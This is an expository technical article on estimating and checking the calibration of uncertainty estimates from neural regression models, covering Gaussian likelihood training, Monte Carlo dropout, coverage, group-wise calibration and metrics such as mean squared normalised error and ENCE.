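# Calibrating the error bars of neural regression models on held-out data

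## How a neural network puts an error bar on a number

Regression is the task of predicting a number from an input, such as the price of a house from its size and district, or the distance to a wall from a photograph. A neural network does this by passing the input through layers of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the outputs come close to known answers, called labels. An ordinary regression network returns only the predicted number. Someone acting on a prediction of 10 usually also wants to know whether the truth probably lies between 9.9 and 10.1 or between 5 and 15. An error bar is the model's estimate of the uncertainty in one prediction, given as a standard deviation or an interval. Calibration is the agreement between estimated uncertainty and observed error.

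In an early example from astronomy, Perreault Levasseur, Hezaveh and Wechsler (2017), in *Uncertainties in Parameters Estimated with Neural Networks*, used simulated images of gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of a foreground galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into arcs and rings. Their network estimated eight quantities per image, including the size of the ring and the magnification, and gave each an error bar. They combined two ideas from machine learning. The network output a noise level with each prediction, and they repeated the predictions with parts of the network switched off at random. The error bars were about right once they had tuned a single setting, the dropout rate, which controls how much of the network is switched off.

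### Learning a variance without variance labels

A network can output a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every possible value of the answer, instead of a single number. The usual choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, because it is defined by just two numbers, the mean μ and the variance σ². The mean is the prediction, and σ, the square root of the variance, is the error bar. If the Gaussian is right, the true value falls within one σ of the mean 68.3% of the time. This requires only a small change to the network. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describe a "two-head" design, in which one shared body feeds two output layers, one for the mean and one for the variance.

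Training the mean is easy, since the data contain the right answer y for each input. Nobody has a column of right answers for σ². The way round this is to choose a loss (the quantity that training makes small) in which both outputs appear. Take the probability density that the predicted Gaussian assigns to the observed y, take its negative logarithm, and drop the constant. What remains is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

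$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

Suppose the prediction misses by 3, so the squared error is 9. A stated variance of 1 gives a loss of 4.5, because dividing by a small variance leaves the squared-error term large. A stated variance of 100 makes that term nearly zero, but the logarithm brings the loss to about 2.35. The loss reaches its minimum, about 1.60, at a variance of 9. Its derivative with respect to σ² is (σ² − (y − μ)²) / 2σ⁴, which is zero only when the variance equals the squared error.

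A single error is weak evidence of the typical error. But a network that has not memorised its examples has to give similar inputs similar variances, and the average loss over many similar inputs is lowest when σ² equals their expected squared error. The network can therefore learn the variance from the ordinary labels, without "uncertainty labels", as Kendall and Gal (2017) point out in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* In practice, they have the network output s = log σ² and rewrite the loss as ½e^(−s)(y − μ)² + ½s, which keeps the variance positive and prevents division by zero. The lensing network used the same form.

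There is some theoretical reason to trust this loss. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) notes that the log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true distribution. But that expectation is over all possible data, and training uses only a finite sample. The paper warns that the fit "might overfit". A flexible network can fit the sample too closely, shrinking its training errors and then σ² to match.

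The loss can also make the error bars too wide. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) used it to train a network on a sine wave with very little noise. After ten million updates the network still had not fitted part of the curve, whereas one trained with squared-error loss reached the best fit in a hundred thousand. The loss divides the gradient for the mean by the predicted variance, σ², so where the early fit is poor, σ² grows, the corrections to the mean shrink, and the fit stays poor. The error from this poor fit is then counted as noise. Their remedy is to multiply each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some of the lost weight to the badly fitted points.

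### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the model

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as noise from a grainy detector or an imprecise measurement, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which more or better training data could reduce. The predicted σ² is meant to estimate the aleatoric part.

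Kendall and Gal showed the difference with a network that estimates the depth of each pixel in a photograph. They trained it on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D, a collection of laser-scanned scenes. Average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while aleatoric variance barely changed (0.506, 0.521, 0.485). When they gave the network trained on all of Make3D indoor pictures from another collection, unlike anything in its training, epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and aleatoric variance fell slightly to 0.461. A user who looked only at the predicted σ² would therefore have seen no sign that the pictures were unfamiliar.

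The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in a working network than in the definitions. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues observe that a network that predicts badly learns a larger σ to account for its own errors. Kendall and Gal found that a model with only one of the two kinds of uncertainty partly compensates for the missing one. It is therefore safer to read the two numbers as the outputs of two procedures than as measurements of two separate things.

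### Monte Carlo dropout

Estimating the epistemic part takes some way of asking how different the prediction would have been had training produced a different, equally plausible network. The cheapest widely used answer starts from dropout, a technique against overfitting. In each forward pass (one run of an input through the network) dropout sets every unit to zero with probability p, the dropout rate. The keep rate is 1 − p. Practitioners normally switch dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at prediction time and using the spread of repeated passes as an uncertainty estimate. This is Monte Carlo dropout. With a two-output network it runs as follows:

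1. Train the network with dropout before every weight layer, using the Gaussian loss above.
2. Feed a new input through the network T times with dropout on, drawing a fresh random set of dropped units each time, and record the mean μₜ and variance σₜ² from each pass.
3. Average the T means. This is the prediction, μ̄.
4. Compute the variance of the T means around μ̄, add the average of the T predicted variances, and take the square root. This is the error bar.

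Step 4 in symbols is the total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2$$

If four passes give means of 9, 10, 11 and 10, each with a predicted variance of 4, the prediction is the average of the means, 10. The means deviate from it by −1, 0, 1 and 0, so their variance is 2/4 = 0.5. Adding the average predicted variance gives 4.5, and the square root is about 2.1. The model's output is therefore 10 ± 2.1. If the predictive distribution is close to Gaussian, the predicted probability that the true value lies between 7.9 and 12.1 is 68.3%. Nearly all of that width comes from the predicted noise. The spread of the means alone would give an error bar of 0.7.

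Perreault Levasseur and colleagues calculated the same total differently. They added a random draw from a Gaussian to each pass's prediction, using that pass's variance, and computed their intervals from the resulting values. This method does not assume that the final distribution is Gaussian.

Gal and Ghahramani's original version added one constant noise level for all inputs, which they chose by the likelihood of held-out data. Kendall and Gal later added the input-dependent σ². In Gal and Ghahramani's equations, p is the probability of keeping a unit, not dropping it. The lensing study also reports keep rates, from 80% to 99%, which correspond to dropout rates from 20% down to 1%.

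The number of passes varies between studies. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots and found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate, Kendall and Gal used 50, and the lensing study used 2,000. More passes make the estimate of the spread steadier but do not bring the spread closer to the real error.

Gal and Ghahramani give a Bayesian reason to treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Given the training data, many settings of the weights are plausible, and a full Bayesian treatment would average over all of them in proportion to their probability. They proved that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximation to this distribution over weights for a statistical model called the deep Gaussian process, so each random set of dropped units acts as a draw from the approximation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible approximation has to depend on the data,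 and a dropout rate fixed in advance does not. They find it more plausible to see dropout as averaging over many networks that share weights. The dispute matters less for calibration than it may seem, because under either interpretation somebody has to choose the dropout rate, and the rate changes the spread.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed an alternative, the deep ensemble, which trains several networks (five by default) from different random starting weights and combines their outputs with the same total-variance formula. Quantile regression, another way to get error bars, trains a network to output chosen percentiles of the answer directly, such as the 5th and 95th, without assuming a bell curve.

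### Training, validation, calibration and test sets

Besides fitting the weights, someone has to choose the dropout rate, the number of layers and the length of training, and each choice needs data to judge it by. The training set is the labelled data used to fit the weights. The validation set is labelled data kept out of training and used to choose settings such as the dropout rate. A calibration set is also kept out of training, but it is used to fit a correction to error bars that are otherwise finished. For instance, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of three-dimensional object detection, divides each predicted variance by a constant fitted on a calibration set, a method it calls temperature scaling. Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from held-out errors, also needs a calibration set. The test set is used only for the final check.

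Training data cannot replace the validation set, because the weights have already been fitted to the training labels. If a network misses by about 1 on its training examples and by about 3 on new ones, an error bar of 1 would look perfectly calibrated on the training set but be three times too small in use. Comparing dropout rates on the training set would also be misleading, because each rate would be judged by errors smaller than those the network will make on new data, and the gap differs between rates. Dropout limits how closely a network fits its training examples, so a low rate will tend to look better on those examples than it really is.

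### Nothing guarantees the 2.1

An error bar of 2.1 computed this way is not guaranteed to match the real error. The predicted variance of 4 reflects errors on training data, with the faults already described. The 0.5 from the repeated passes reflects how much the output changes when units drop out, which depends on the architecture and the dropout rate as well as the data.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether the spread at least grows where training data is missing. They generated noisy points from a known curve, left a gap in the middle of the training data, and compared Monte Carlo dropout with two fuller Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process and a neural network with sampled weights. The two Bayesian methods gave wider intervals inside the gap, but the dropout intervals were about as wide there as elsewhere,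 even when the experiment was repeated with other random starting weights. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout variance was again flat, although the actual errors in the unsampled region were large.

These were small networks on toy problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method. Gal and Ghahramani had earlier used much larger networks on carbon dioxide records and seen the spread widen away from the data, though only with one of the two nonlinear functions they tried. *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, describes a dropout network filling in missing stretches of a solar record. Its uncertainty rose over the gaps but was still considerably too small. Whether the error bars widen in the right places therefore depends on the setup, and their size needs checking even when they do.

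*Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup* (2026) tests Monte Carlo dropout with 200 passes per detector pulse and no term for aleatoric uncertainty. Before any correction, the nominal probability of the intervals differed from the fraction that contained the true value by 0.33 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The missing aleatoric term may explain part of that gap.

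The epistemic part cannot be checked directly on its own because, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, model uncertainty has no true value to compare it with. The total uncertainty can be checked against the model's errors on held-out labelled data. This takes many predictions, because a single large error may be bad luck rather than a sign that the error bar is too small. If the model predicts 10 ± 2.1 and the true value is 14, for example, the error bar may still be sound, since a correct Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.1 allows an error of 4 or more about 6% of the time.

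## Coverage: counting how often the truth falls inside the interval

The simplest check over many predictions is a count. For every prediction, take an interval at a chosen nominal level, the probability with which the interval should contain the true value. The coverage is the fraction of intervals that do contain it. Valdenegro-Toro defines it as

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,]$$

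where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of interval i, yᵢ is the true value, and the bracket counts 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If 683 of 1,000 intervals at the 68.3% level contain the truth, coverage matches the nominal level. If only 500 do, the intervals are too narrow or sit in the wrong place, and if 900 do, they are too wide.

### Turning repeated passes into an interval

The quickest way to construct an interval is to assume a Gaussian distribution. The 68.3% interval is then the prediction plus or minus one error bar, and the 95% interval is plus or minus 1.96 error bars. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, warn that a Gaussian built from the mean and variance of dropout passes will be miscalibrated if the real data are not Gaussian.

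The alternative is to take the interval directly from the sampled values. One way is to use quantiles. With 200 sorted samples, dropping the five lowest and the five highest leaves a 95% interval. Another is to use the highest-density region, the smallest region that holds the chosen share of the probability. For samples with a single peak, this is the narrowest interval that contains, say, 68.3% of them.

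The quantile interval and the highest-density region are the same for a bell curve but differ for a lopsided distribution. Suppose the predictive distribution is exponential with a mean of 1, which peaks at zero and has a long upper tail. The 68.3% quantile interval runs from 0.17 to 1.84, and the 68.3% highest-density region runs from 0 to 1.15. If the distribution is right, both contain the truth 68.3% of the time, but the highest-density region is about a third shorter and misses only when the truth lies above it. Comparing the interval widths of two models is therefore fair only if both use the same construction.

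The samples also have to include the noise in the data. In the earlier example of 10 ± 2.1, the spread of the passes alone gives an interval of ±0.7, which would cover only 26% of errors with a standard deviation of 2.1.

### The calibration curve

Coverage at one level can come out right while other levels are wrong. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore define calibration over all levels at once. For each input the model states a full distribution, and from it the quantile F⁻¹(p), the value below which the truth should fall with probability p. The model is calibrated if, as the number of test cases n grows,

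$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{y_t \le F_t^{-1}(p)\} \to p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

For a calibrated model, the interval between any two quantiles p₁ and p₂ has coverage p₂ − p₁. The calibration curve plots the observed fraction against the nominal level for a chosen set of levels. If the model is calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal.

Two versions of this plot are in use, and they look different for the same fault. Valdenegro-Toro plots the coverage of intervals centred on the prediction. A curve below the diagonal then means overconfidence (error bars too narrow) and a curve above it underconfidence, and one model can show both at different levels. Kuleshov and colleagues plot the fraction of true values below each quantile. There, narrow error bars give an S-shape, too high at low levels and too low at high ones, because too many true values lie beyond both ends.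 For Gaussian errors the figures are:

| Fault | Coverage of the centred 68.3% interval | True values below the stated 10% quantile | True values below the stated 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 10% | 90% |
| Error bars half the right size | 38% | 26% | 74% |
| Error bars twice the right size | 95% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Error bars right, predictions too high by one error bar | 48% | 39% | 99% |

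The last row matters in practice because, with centred intervals, a constant bias looks just like overconfidence. Someone who sees 48% coverage may widen error bars that were fine instead of correcting the prediction. The one-sided plot distinguishes the two faults because a bias shifts the whole curve to one side of the diagonal.

A calibration error condenses the curve into a number. Kuleshov and colleagues add up the squared gaps between nominal and observed levels, optionally with weights. Others average the squared or absolute gaps; the 0.33 in the photon-pileup study was such an average. For error bars half the right size, the gaps at the 50%, 68.3% and 95% levels are 0.24, 0.30 and 0.28. Their mean is 0.27, the sum of their squares is 0.22, and the mean of their squares is 0.07. Calibration errors from two papers are comparable only if both used the same formula and the same levels.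 The software library *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021) uses 99 levels, from 0.01 to 0.99. All these summaries discard the sign of the gap, so they do not show whether the error bars are too wide or too narrow.

### How many test cases a verdict needs

Measured coverage is itself uncertain, because it comes from a finite number of hits and misses. If the true coverage is c and the n test cases are independent, the standard error of the measured coverage is

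$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

| Test cases | Standard error at 68.3% | Standard error at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

With 200 cases, a measured coverage of 65% at the 68.3% level is only one standard error low, which is unremarkable. With 1,000 cases, the same coverage is more than two standard errors low and deserves attention.

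The same formula shows how large a fault a test can detect. Error bars that are 10% too small lower the coverage of Gaussian errors from 68.3% to 63.2%, a gap of 5.1 points. A tester who flags coverage more than two standard errors from nominal will catch this fault only about a third of the time with 200 test cases, and about nine times in ten with 1,000. It takes nearly 9,000 cases for a one-point gap to equal two standard errors. Error bars that are noticeably wrong can therefore pass a test on 200 cases, and two models with measured coverage of 67% and 70% on that many cases may have the same true coverage.

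Chance also raises the calibration error, because gaps in either direction count as error. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected mean absolute gap of about 0.022 on 200 test cases and 0.010 on 1,000. The points on a calibration curve are also not independent, because every level reuses the same test cases, so a few atypical cases can shift a long stretch of the curve.

### What dropout intervals scored

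In an early large study of coverage, *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) found that 95% intervals from Monte Carlo dropout averaged only about 60% coverage across nine standard regression datasets. They took the intervals from quantiles of 200 dropout passes. Coverage ranged from 36% on wine quality to 92% on a naval propulsion dataset. The shortfall is too large to be explained by sampling error, and it arose because the intervals were too narrow. On the wine data, the dropout intervals had an average width of 0.78 standard deviations of the label, compared with 3.16 for plain linear regression, whose intervals covered 94%.

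The set-up helps explain the result. Kompa and colleagues chose their networks' settings by predictive accuracy on validation data, not by coverage, and their description of the intervals mentions no aleatoric term. The study is therefore better evidence of how dropout performed as it was commonly used than of how well it can perform.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, got quite different results when estimating blood pressure from photoplethysmography, the optical pulse signal that smartwatches record. Its error bars combined the uncertainty from dropout with a variance that the networks predicted. With a dropout rate of 5%, the 68.3% intervals contained the true value between 66% and 75% of the time across two networks, two ways of splitting the data, and both systolic and diastolic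 pressure.

These predictions had good coverage but were not very accurate. For systolic pressure in patients absent from the training data, coverage was 67% with either network. The average error was about 12.5 mmHg, compared with 14.9 mmHg for always guessing the training-set median. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a forecast that ignores the input and always gives the overall distribution of the answers is perfectly calibrated but useless. A report of coverage should therefore include a measure of sharpness, such as the average interval width.

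The blood-pressure test also shows how treating segments as independent can understate the standard error. Its 57,600 signal segments would give a standard error of 0.2 points if they were independent, but they came from 144 patients, about 400 segments each. If the intervals for each patient's segments either all contained the truth or all missed it, the standard error would be 3.9 points. The actual value lies somewhere between the two.

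### A good average over two badly served groups

Suppose half the test cases are clean signals and half are noisy ones. The errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in the clean group and 3 in the noisy group. The model cannot distinguish the two groups and gives every prediction an error bar of 1.77.

In the clean group, ±1.77 is 1.77 standard deviations and covers 92% of cases. In the noisy group, it is 0.59 standard deviations and covers 44%. The average coverage is 68.4%, close to the nominal 68.3%, but the error bar is wrong for every case because it is too wide in the clean group and too narrow in the noisy group.

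The full calibration curve partly reveals this problem. Intervals at the 50% level cover 54% of cases and those at the 95% level only 88%, because a mixture of narrow and wide errors has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. But a model can have the right overall coverage at every level and still be miscalibrated for both groups. This happens if it predicts the pooled distribution of all the errors instead of a Gaussian. Its 95% interval is then ±4.93, which covers practically all of the clean cases and 90% of the noisy ones, for an average of 95%.

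Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a method with a nominal error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. Both groups can object to calling 5% their probability of error. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could contain the actual reduction for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

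These examples call for three separate meanings of "calibrated":

- **Average calibration** means that coverage matches the nominal level over the whole population. The single error bar of 1.77 achieves this at the 68.3% level.
- **Group-wise calibration** means that coverage also matches within each of a set of stated groups, such as clean and noisy signals, or patients under and over 25.
- **Input-by-input calibration** means that coverage matches for every individual input: among all cases with exactly these measurements, 68.3% of the true values would fall inside the interval. Statisticians call this conditional coverage, and the average kind marginal coverage.

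Whether a user needs uncertainties that are reliable for each prediction or only on average depends on the decision. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, advise that if a clinician will base a diagnosis on one prediction, the reliability of that prediction's own uncertainty is what matters. For an insurer who pools thousands of predictions, reliability on average might be enough.

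Average coverage loosely limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that if average coverage is at least 1 − α, then for any fraction δ, at least 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With 95% average coverage, at least half of all inputs have coverage of 90% or more, and at least nine-tenths have 50% or more. With 68.3% average coverage, at least half have 37% or more. The bound falls to zero at δ = 0.317, since 31.7% of inputs could have no coverage if the intervals for the rest never missed.

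### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Calibration is hard even to observe for individual inputs. A continuous input, such as an image or a pulse signal, practically never occurs twice, so each input gives only one hit or miss, which is not enough to calculate a rate and compare it with 68.3%.

Coverage at every input is also impossible to guarantee in a useful form. Vovk, building on work by Lei and Wasserman, proved that if a method guarantees it for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals will usually be infinitely long. If an input x never recurs exactly, there is a region around it so small that the data almost certainly contain no case from it. Suppose a second world is identical to the first except that the true answers inside this region are near one million. The data look the same in both worlds, so the method gives the same interval at x. The guarantee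 has to hold in both, so that interval must usually extend to one million. The same argument works for any other number, and no finite interval can include them all.

The theorem leaves two options. If inputs recur, for example when the only input is a blood group, a method can collect the cases that share an input and measure their errors. Otherwise it needs an assumption, typically that similar inputs have similar errors. A network that learns a variance from its training data already relies on this assumption, so its error bars are reliable only as far as the assumption holds. The stronger the assumption, the less data the method needs. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) shows that without any assumption, estimates of the quantiles at each input can converge arbitrarily slowly.

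A weaker goal is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however anyone defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to use 99.5% intervals for everybody. If a tenth of the population had more than 5% misses, that group alone would push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions, no method can do essentially better in expected interval length. For Gaussian errors the 99.5% interval is 43% wider than the 95% one, and for errors with heavy tails the difference can be far greater. The goal is hard to meet because "every group" includes absurd groups made up of exactly the cases whose intervals missed the truth.

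### Worst-group coverage

The practical substitute is to name a limited number of groups in advance, measure coverage in each, and report the lowest. Vovk showed that conformal prediction is guaranteed to achieve the nominal coverage within each group if it uses separate held-out errors for each and the data are exchangeable. Data are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

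The groups should be based on the inputs or on facts known at the time of prediction. Harris and colleagues suggest grouping by the input's signal-to-noise ratio. Many checks, including some of the variance-based ones in the next section, instead group cases by the size of the stated error bar. Those checks would miss the fault in the two-group example, because every case there has the same error bar. Grouping by signal quality would find it with only 50 cases per group, because coverages of 92% and 44% would each be more than three standard errors from 68.3%.

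Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, the lowest coverage among many groups tends to fall below 68.3% by chance. With ten groups of 100 cases each, the standard error per group is 4.7 points, and the lowest of the ten will on average be about seven points low, at 61%. The fair comparison for the worst group is therefore the lowest coverage expected by chance for that number and size of groups, rather than 68.3%.

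When nobody knows which groups matter, researchers have tried to search for them. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) defines adversarial group calibration, which requires calibration in every subset above a minimum size. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) points out that a finite dataset cannot fully reveal whether a model meets this requirement. *Uncertainty Toolbox* approximates the check by drawing 20 random groups of each size from the test set and recording the worst calibration among them. Random groups are a weak tool for this purpose. In the two-group example, only groups that depend on the input can expose the model's error. Any random draw mixes clean and noisy cases, so its coverage varies around 68.4%, just as it would for a model that was right about both.

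Colombo proposes estimating coverage around each input from its nearest neighbours and reporting the variance of these local estimates. The true variance is zero if coverage is the same everywhere, and in the two-group example it is 0.057, a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. On four real datasets with 95% intervals, Colombo's estimates ranged from 0.007 to 0.015. These estimates are hard to interpret because the method uses so few neighbours, roughly the logarithm of the sample size, or about five for 200 cases. With five neighbours, sampling noise alone would produce a variance of about 0.0095 even if coverage were exactly 95% at every input.

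Some evidence suggests that correcting average calibration can leave the worst-calibrated groups almost unchanged. *Clarifying Trust of Materials Property Predictions using Neural Networks* (2023) measured calibration before and after multiplying all error bars by one fitted constant, for Monte Carlo dropout with 1,000 passes and for two other methods. Average calibration improved greatly, but the most miscalibrated small groups improved only mildly. Chance makes small groups look more miscalibrated than they are, so some of the remaining miscalibration may have been noise. But the two-group example shows why real miscalibration would persist, since a single constant moves both groups' coverage in the same direction when one group needs wider error bars and the other needs narrower ones.

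## Comparing the size of stated and observed errors

Coverage counts a true value just outside its interval the same as one ten error bars away. Checks based on the size of the errors also take into account how far each prediction is from the true value. They can therefore find a fault in the error bars with fewer test cases, but a few extreme errors can dominate the result.

### The mean squared normalised error

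The normalised error is the prediction error divided by the stated standard deviation, z = (y − μ)/σ. If a model predicts 10 ± 2 and the true value is 13, the normalised error is 1.5. If the predictions are unbiased and σ is the true standard deviation of the error, the squared error averages σ², so z² averages 1. Over a test set, therefore,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\approx 1$$

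This holds for any error distribution with a finite variance. A result of 4 means the errors are typically twice as large as the error bars, and a result of 0.25 means they are half as large. Bias also raises the result. If the error bars match the scatter but every prediction is one error bar too high, the result is 2. The plain mean of the normalised errors reveals this bias, since it should be close to zero.

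For Gaussian errors, the average squared ratio of error to error bar has a standard error of √(2/n), or 0.10 with 200 cases. Error bars that are 10% too small raise the average to 1.23. With 200 cases, a tester who flags averages more than two standard errors from 1 will catch this about 60% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for a test of coverage at the 68.3% level. The advantage disappears if the data contain outliers. A single error ten times its error bar adds 0.5 to the average of 200 cases, enough to fail an otherwise sound model, but adds only one miss to a coverage count.

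The two checks can also disagree when both are working properly. In the earlier example of clean and noisy signals, whose errors had standard deviations of 1 and 3, a single error bar of 1.77 gave the right coverage at the 68.3% level. With that error bar, the mean squared normalised error is 1.6. Widening the error bar to 2.24 lowers the mean squared normalised error to 1, but the 68.3% intervals then cover 76% of cases. The pooled errors are not Gaussian, so no single Gaussian has both the right variance and the right 68.3% interval.

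Some researchers compare the mean squared error with the mean stated variance instead of dividing each error by its error bar. Pascal Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, objects that this ignores which error belongs to which error bar. Suppose the typical error is 1 for clean signals and 3 for noisy ones, but a model gives the clean signals an error bar of 3 and the noisy ones an error bar of 1. The mean stated variance and the mean squared error are both 5, so the model passes this test even though its mean squared normalised error is 4.6.

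### What heavy tails do to the verdict

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, applied both checks to nine published sets of predictions from chemistry and materials science. The original researchers had already corrected the error bars in all nine. Pernot put a confidence interval around each result by bootstrapping (recalculating it on many random resamples of the same cases) and passed a set if the interval contained the target value. Five of the nine sets passed one check and failed the other. In a later collection of 33 materials datasets, the two checks gave the same result for only 14.

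Much of the disagreement between the two checks came from a few very large error bars. These inflate the mean stated variance but have little effect on the normalised error, which is divided by the error bar. When Pernot removed the largest 5% of error bars from each of the nine sets, the results of the two checks moved notably closer for three of the five sets on which they had disagreed. The other two sets also had extreme errors, which distort both checks.

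Pernot therefore prefers the mean squared normalised error, but does not consider it fully reliable. A dataset passes the test if the confidence interval for this mean contains 1, and a sound test should pass 95% of perfectly calibrated datasets. Pernot simulated such datasets with 5,000 cases, drawing the normalised errors from Student's t distributions, which resemble a bell curve but have heavier tails at lower "degrees of freedom". The test became unreliable below about 6 degrees of freedom, and at 2.1 it passed only 65% of the datasets. Heavy tails can also make the test pass datasets it should fail. Two of the 33 materials datasets passed despite enormous mean squared normalised errors, because their confidence intervals were wide enough to contain 1.

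An alternative for heavy-tailed data is to check coverage, the share of errors that fall within a stated interval. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) recommends doing this at the 95% level. Compared with a Gaussian of the same variance, a heavy-tailed distribution has more cases near the centre and more far out, and for Student's t the two excesses nearly balance at about two standard deviations. Intervals of ±1.96 error bars therefore cover between 94.5% and 95.5% of cases for any t distribution with more than 3 degrees of freedom. The excesses don't balance at one error bar, and coverage at that width was too high in all 33 materials datasets, including the 18 that passed at the 95% level. Another five failed at the 95% level with coverage slightly too high, and Pernot judged the last ten untestable by either method because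 their tails were too heavy.

Anyone who reports only 68.3% coverage on heavy-tailed data may therefore conclude that the error bars are too wide when their variance is right.

### Expected normalised calibration error

An average over the whole test set can hide error bars that are too small in one place and too large in another. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed a stricter definition of calibration. Among all cases with a stated standard deviation of σ, the mean squared error should be σ², and this should hold for every σ. Since hardly any two cases have exactly the same σ, they group similar ones:

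1. Sort the test cases by stated standard deviation and divide them into B bins of equal size.
2. In each bin, calculate the root mean variance (RMV), the square root of the average stated variance.
3. In the same bin, calculate the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predictions.
4. Take the absolute difference, divide it by the RMV, and average over the bins.

The result is the expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE:

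$$\mathrm{ENCE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_j-\mathrm{RMSE}_j|}{\mathrm{RMV}_j}$$

If the stated uncertainty in one bin is 1.0 and the observed error is 1.5, the relative gap is 0.5. If they are 2.0 and 2.2 in a second bin, the relative gap is 0.1. The ENCE over these two bins is the average of the relative gaps, 0.3, often written as 30%.

That average does not show that the calibration error is large for the confident predictions and small for the others. It also drops the sign of the gap, so Levi and colleagues recommend plotting each bin's RMSE against its RMV. In this reliability diagram, points above the diagonal mean that the error bars are too small. Levi and colleagues tested an object detector that predicts the position and size of a box around each car or pedestrian in road scenes. Before any correction, the ENCE was between 13% and 25% for the four numbers that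 define a box, and the curves lay entirely above the diagonal.

Because the ENCE divides by the stated uncertainty, it penalizes error bars that are too narrow more than error bars that are too wide by the same factor. Error bars half the right size give an ENCE of 100%, while error bars twice the right size give only 50%. Error bars that are too wide can never raise the ENCE above 100%.

### The number of bins changes the answer

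As with the calibration error based on coverage, chance alone keeps the ENCE of a perfectly calibrated model above zero. In a bin of k cases with Gaussian errors, it moves the RMSE by roughly 1/√(2k) of its value. For n cases in B bins, the expected ENCE is then about √(B/(πn)):

| Test cases | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9% | 12.6% | 17.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
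| 5,000 | 1.8% | 2.5% | 3.6% |

*Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) shows, in simulations and on real data, that the ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins. With 5,000 simulated cases and 36 bins, a perfectly calibrated model had an ENCE of 5%. Some published studies have used about ten bins and others far more, so an ENCE of 5% in one paper and 8% in another may describe equally good error bars.

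The problem mainly affects models that are close to calibrated. If the error bars are badly wrong, the gaps in all bins are large and have the same sign, and the number of bins matters little. For one materials dataset, Pernot found an ENCE of about 30% before correction and had no doubt that the error bars were miscalibrated.

Pernot's remedy is to calculate the ENCE for several numbers of bins, fit a straight line against √B, and take the intercept at zero. If the model is calibrated, the confidence interval for the intercept should include zero. For predicted energies of 13,885 molecules from the QM9 collection, the published ENCE was about 5% with 15 bins, but the intercept was 1.9%, with an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points. The error bars therefore had a small but real miscalibration, less than half the published figure. For the materials dataset with the initial ENCE of about 30%,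 the intercept after correction was still 6%, with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point.

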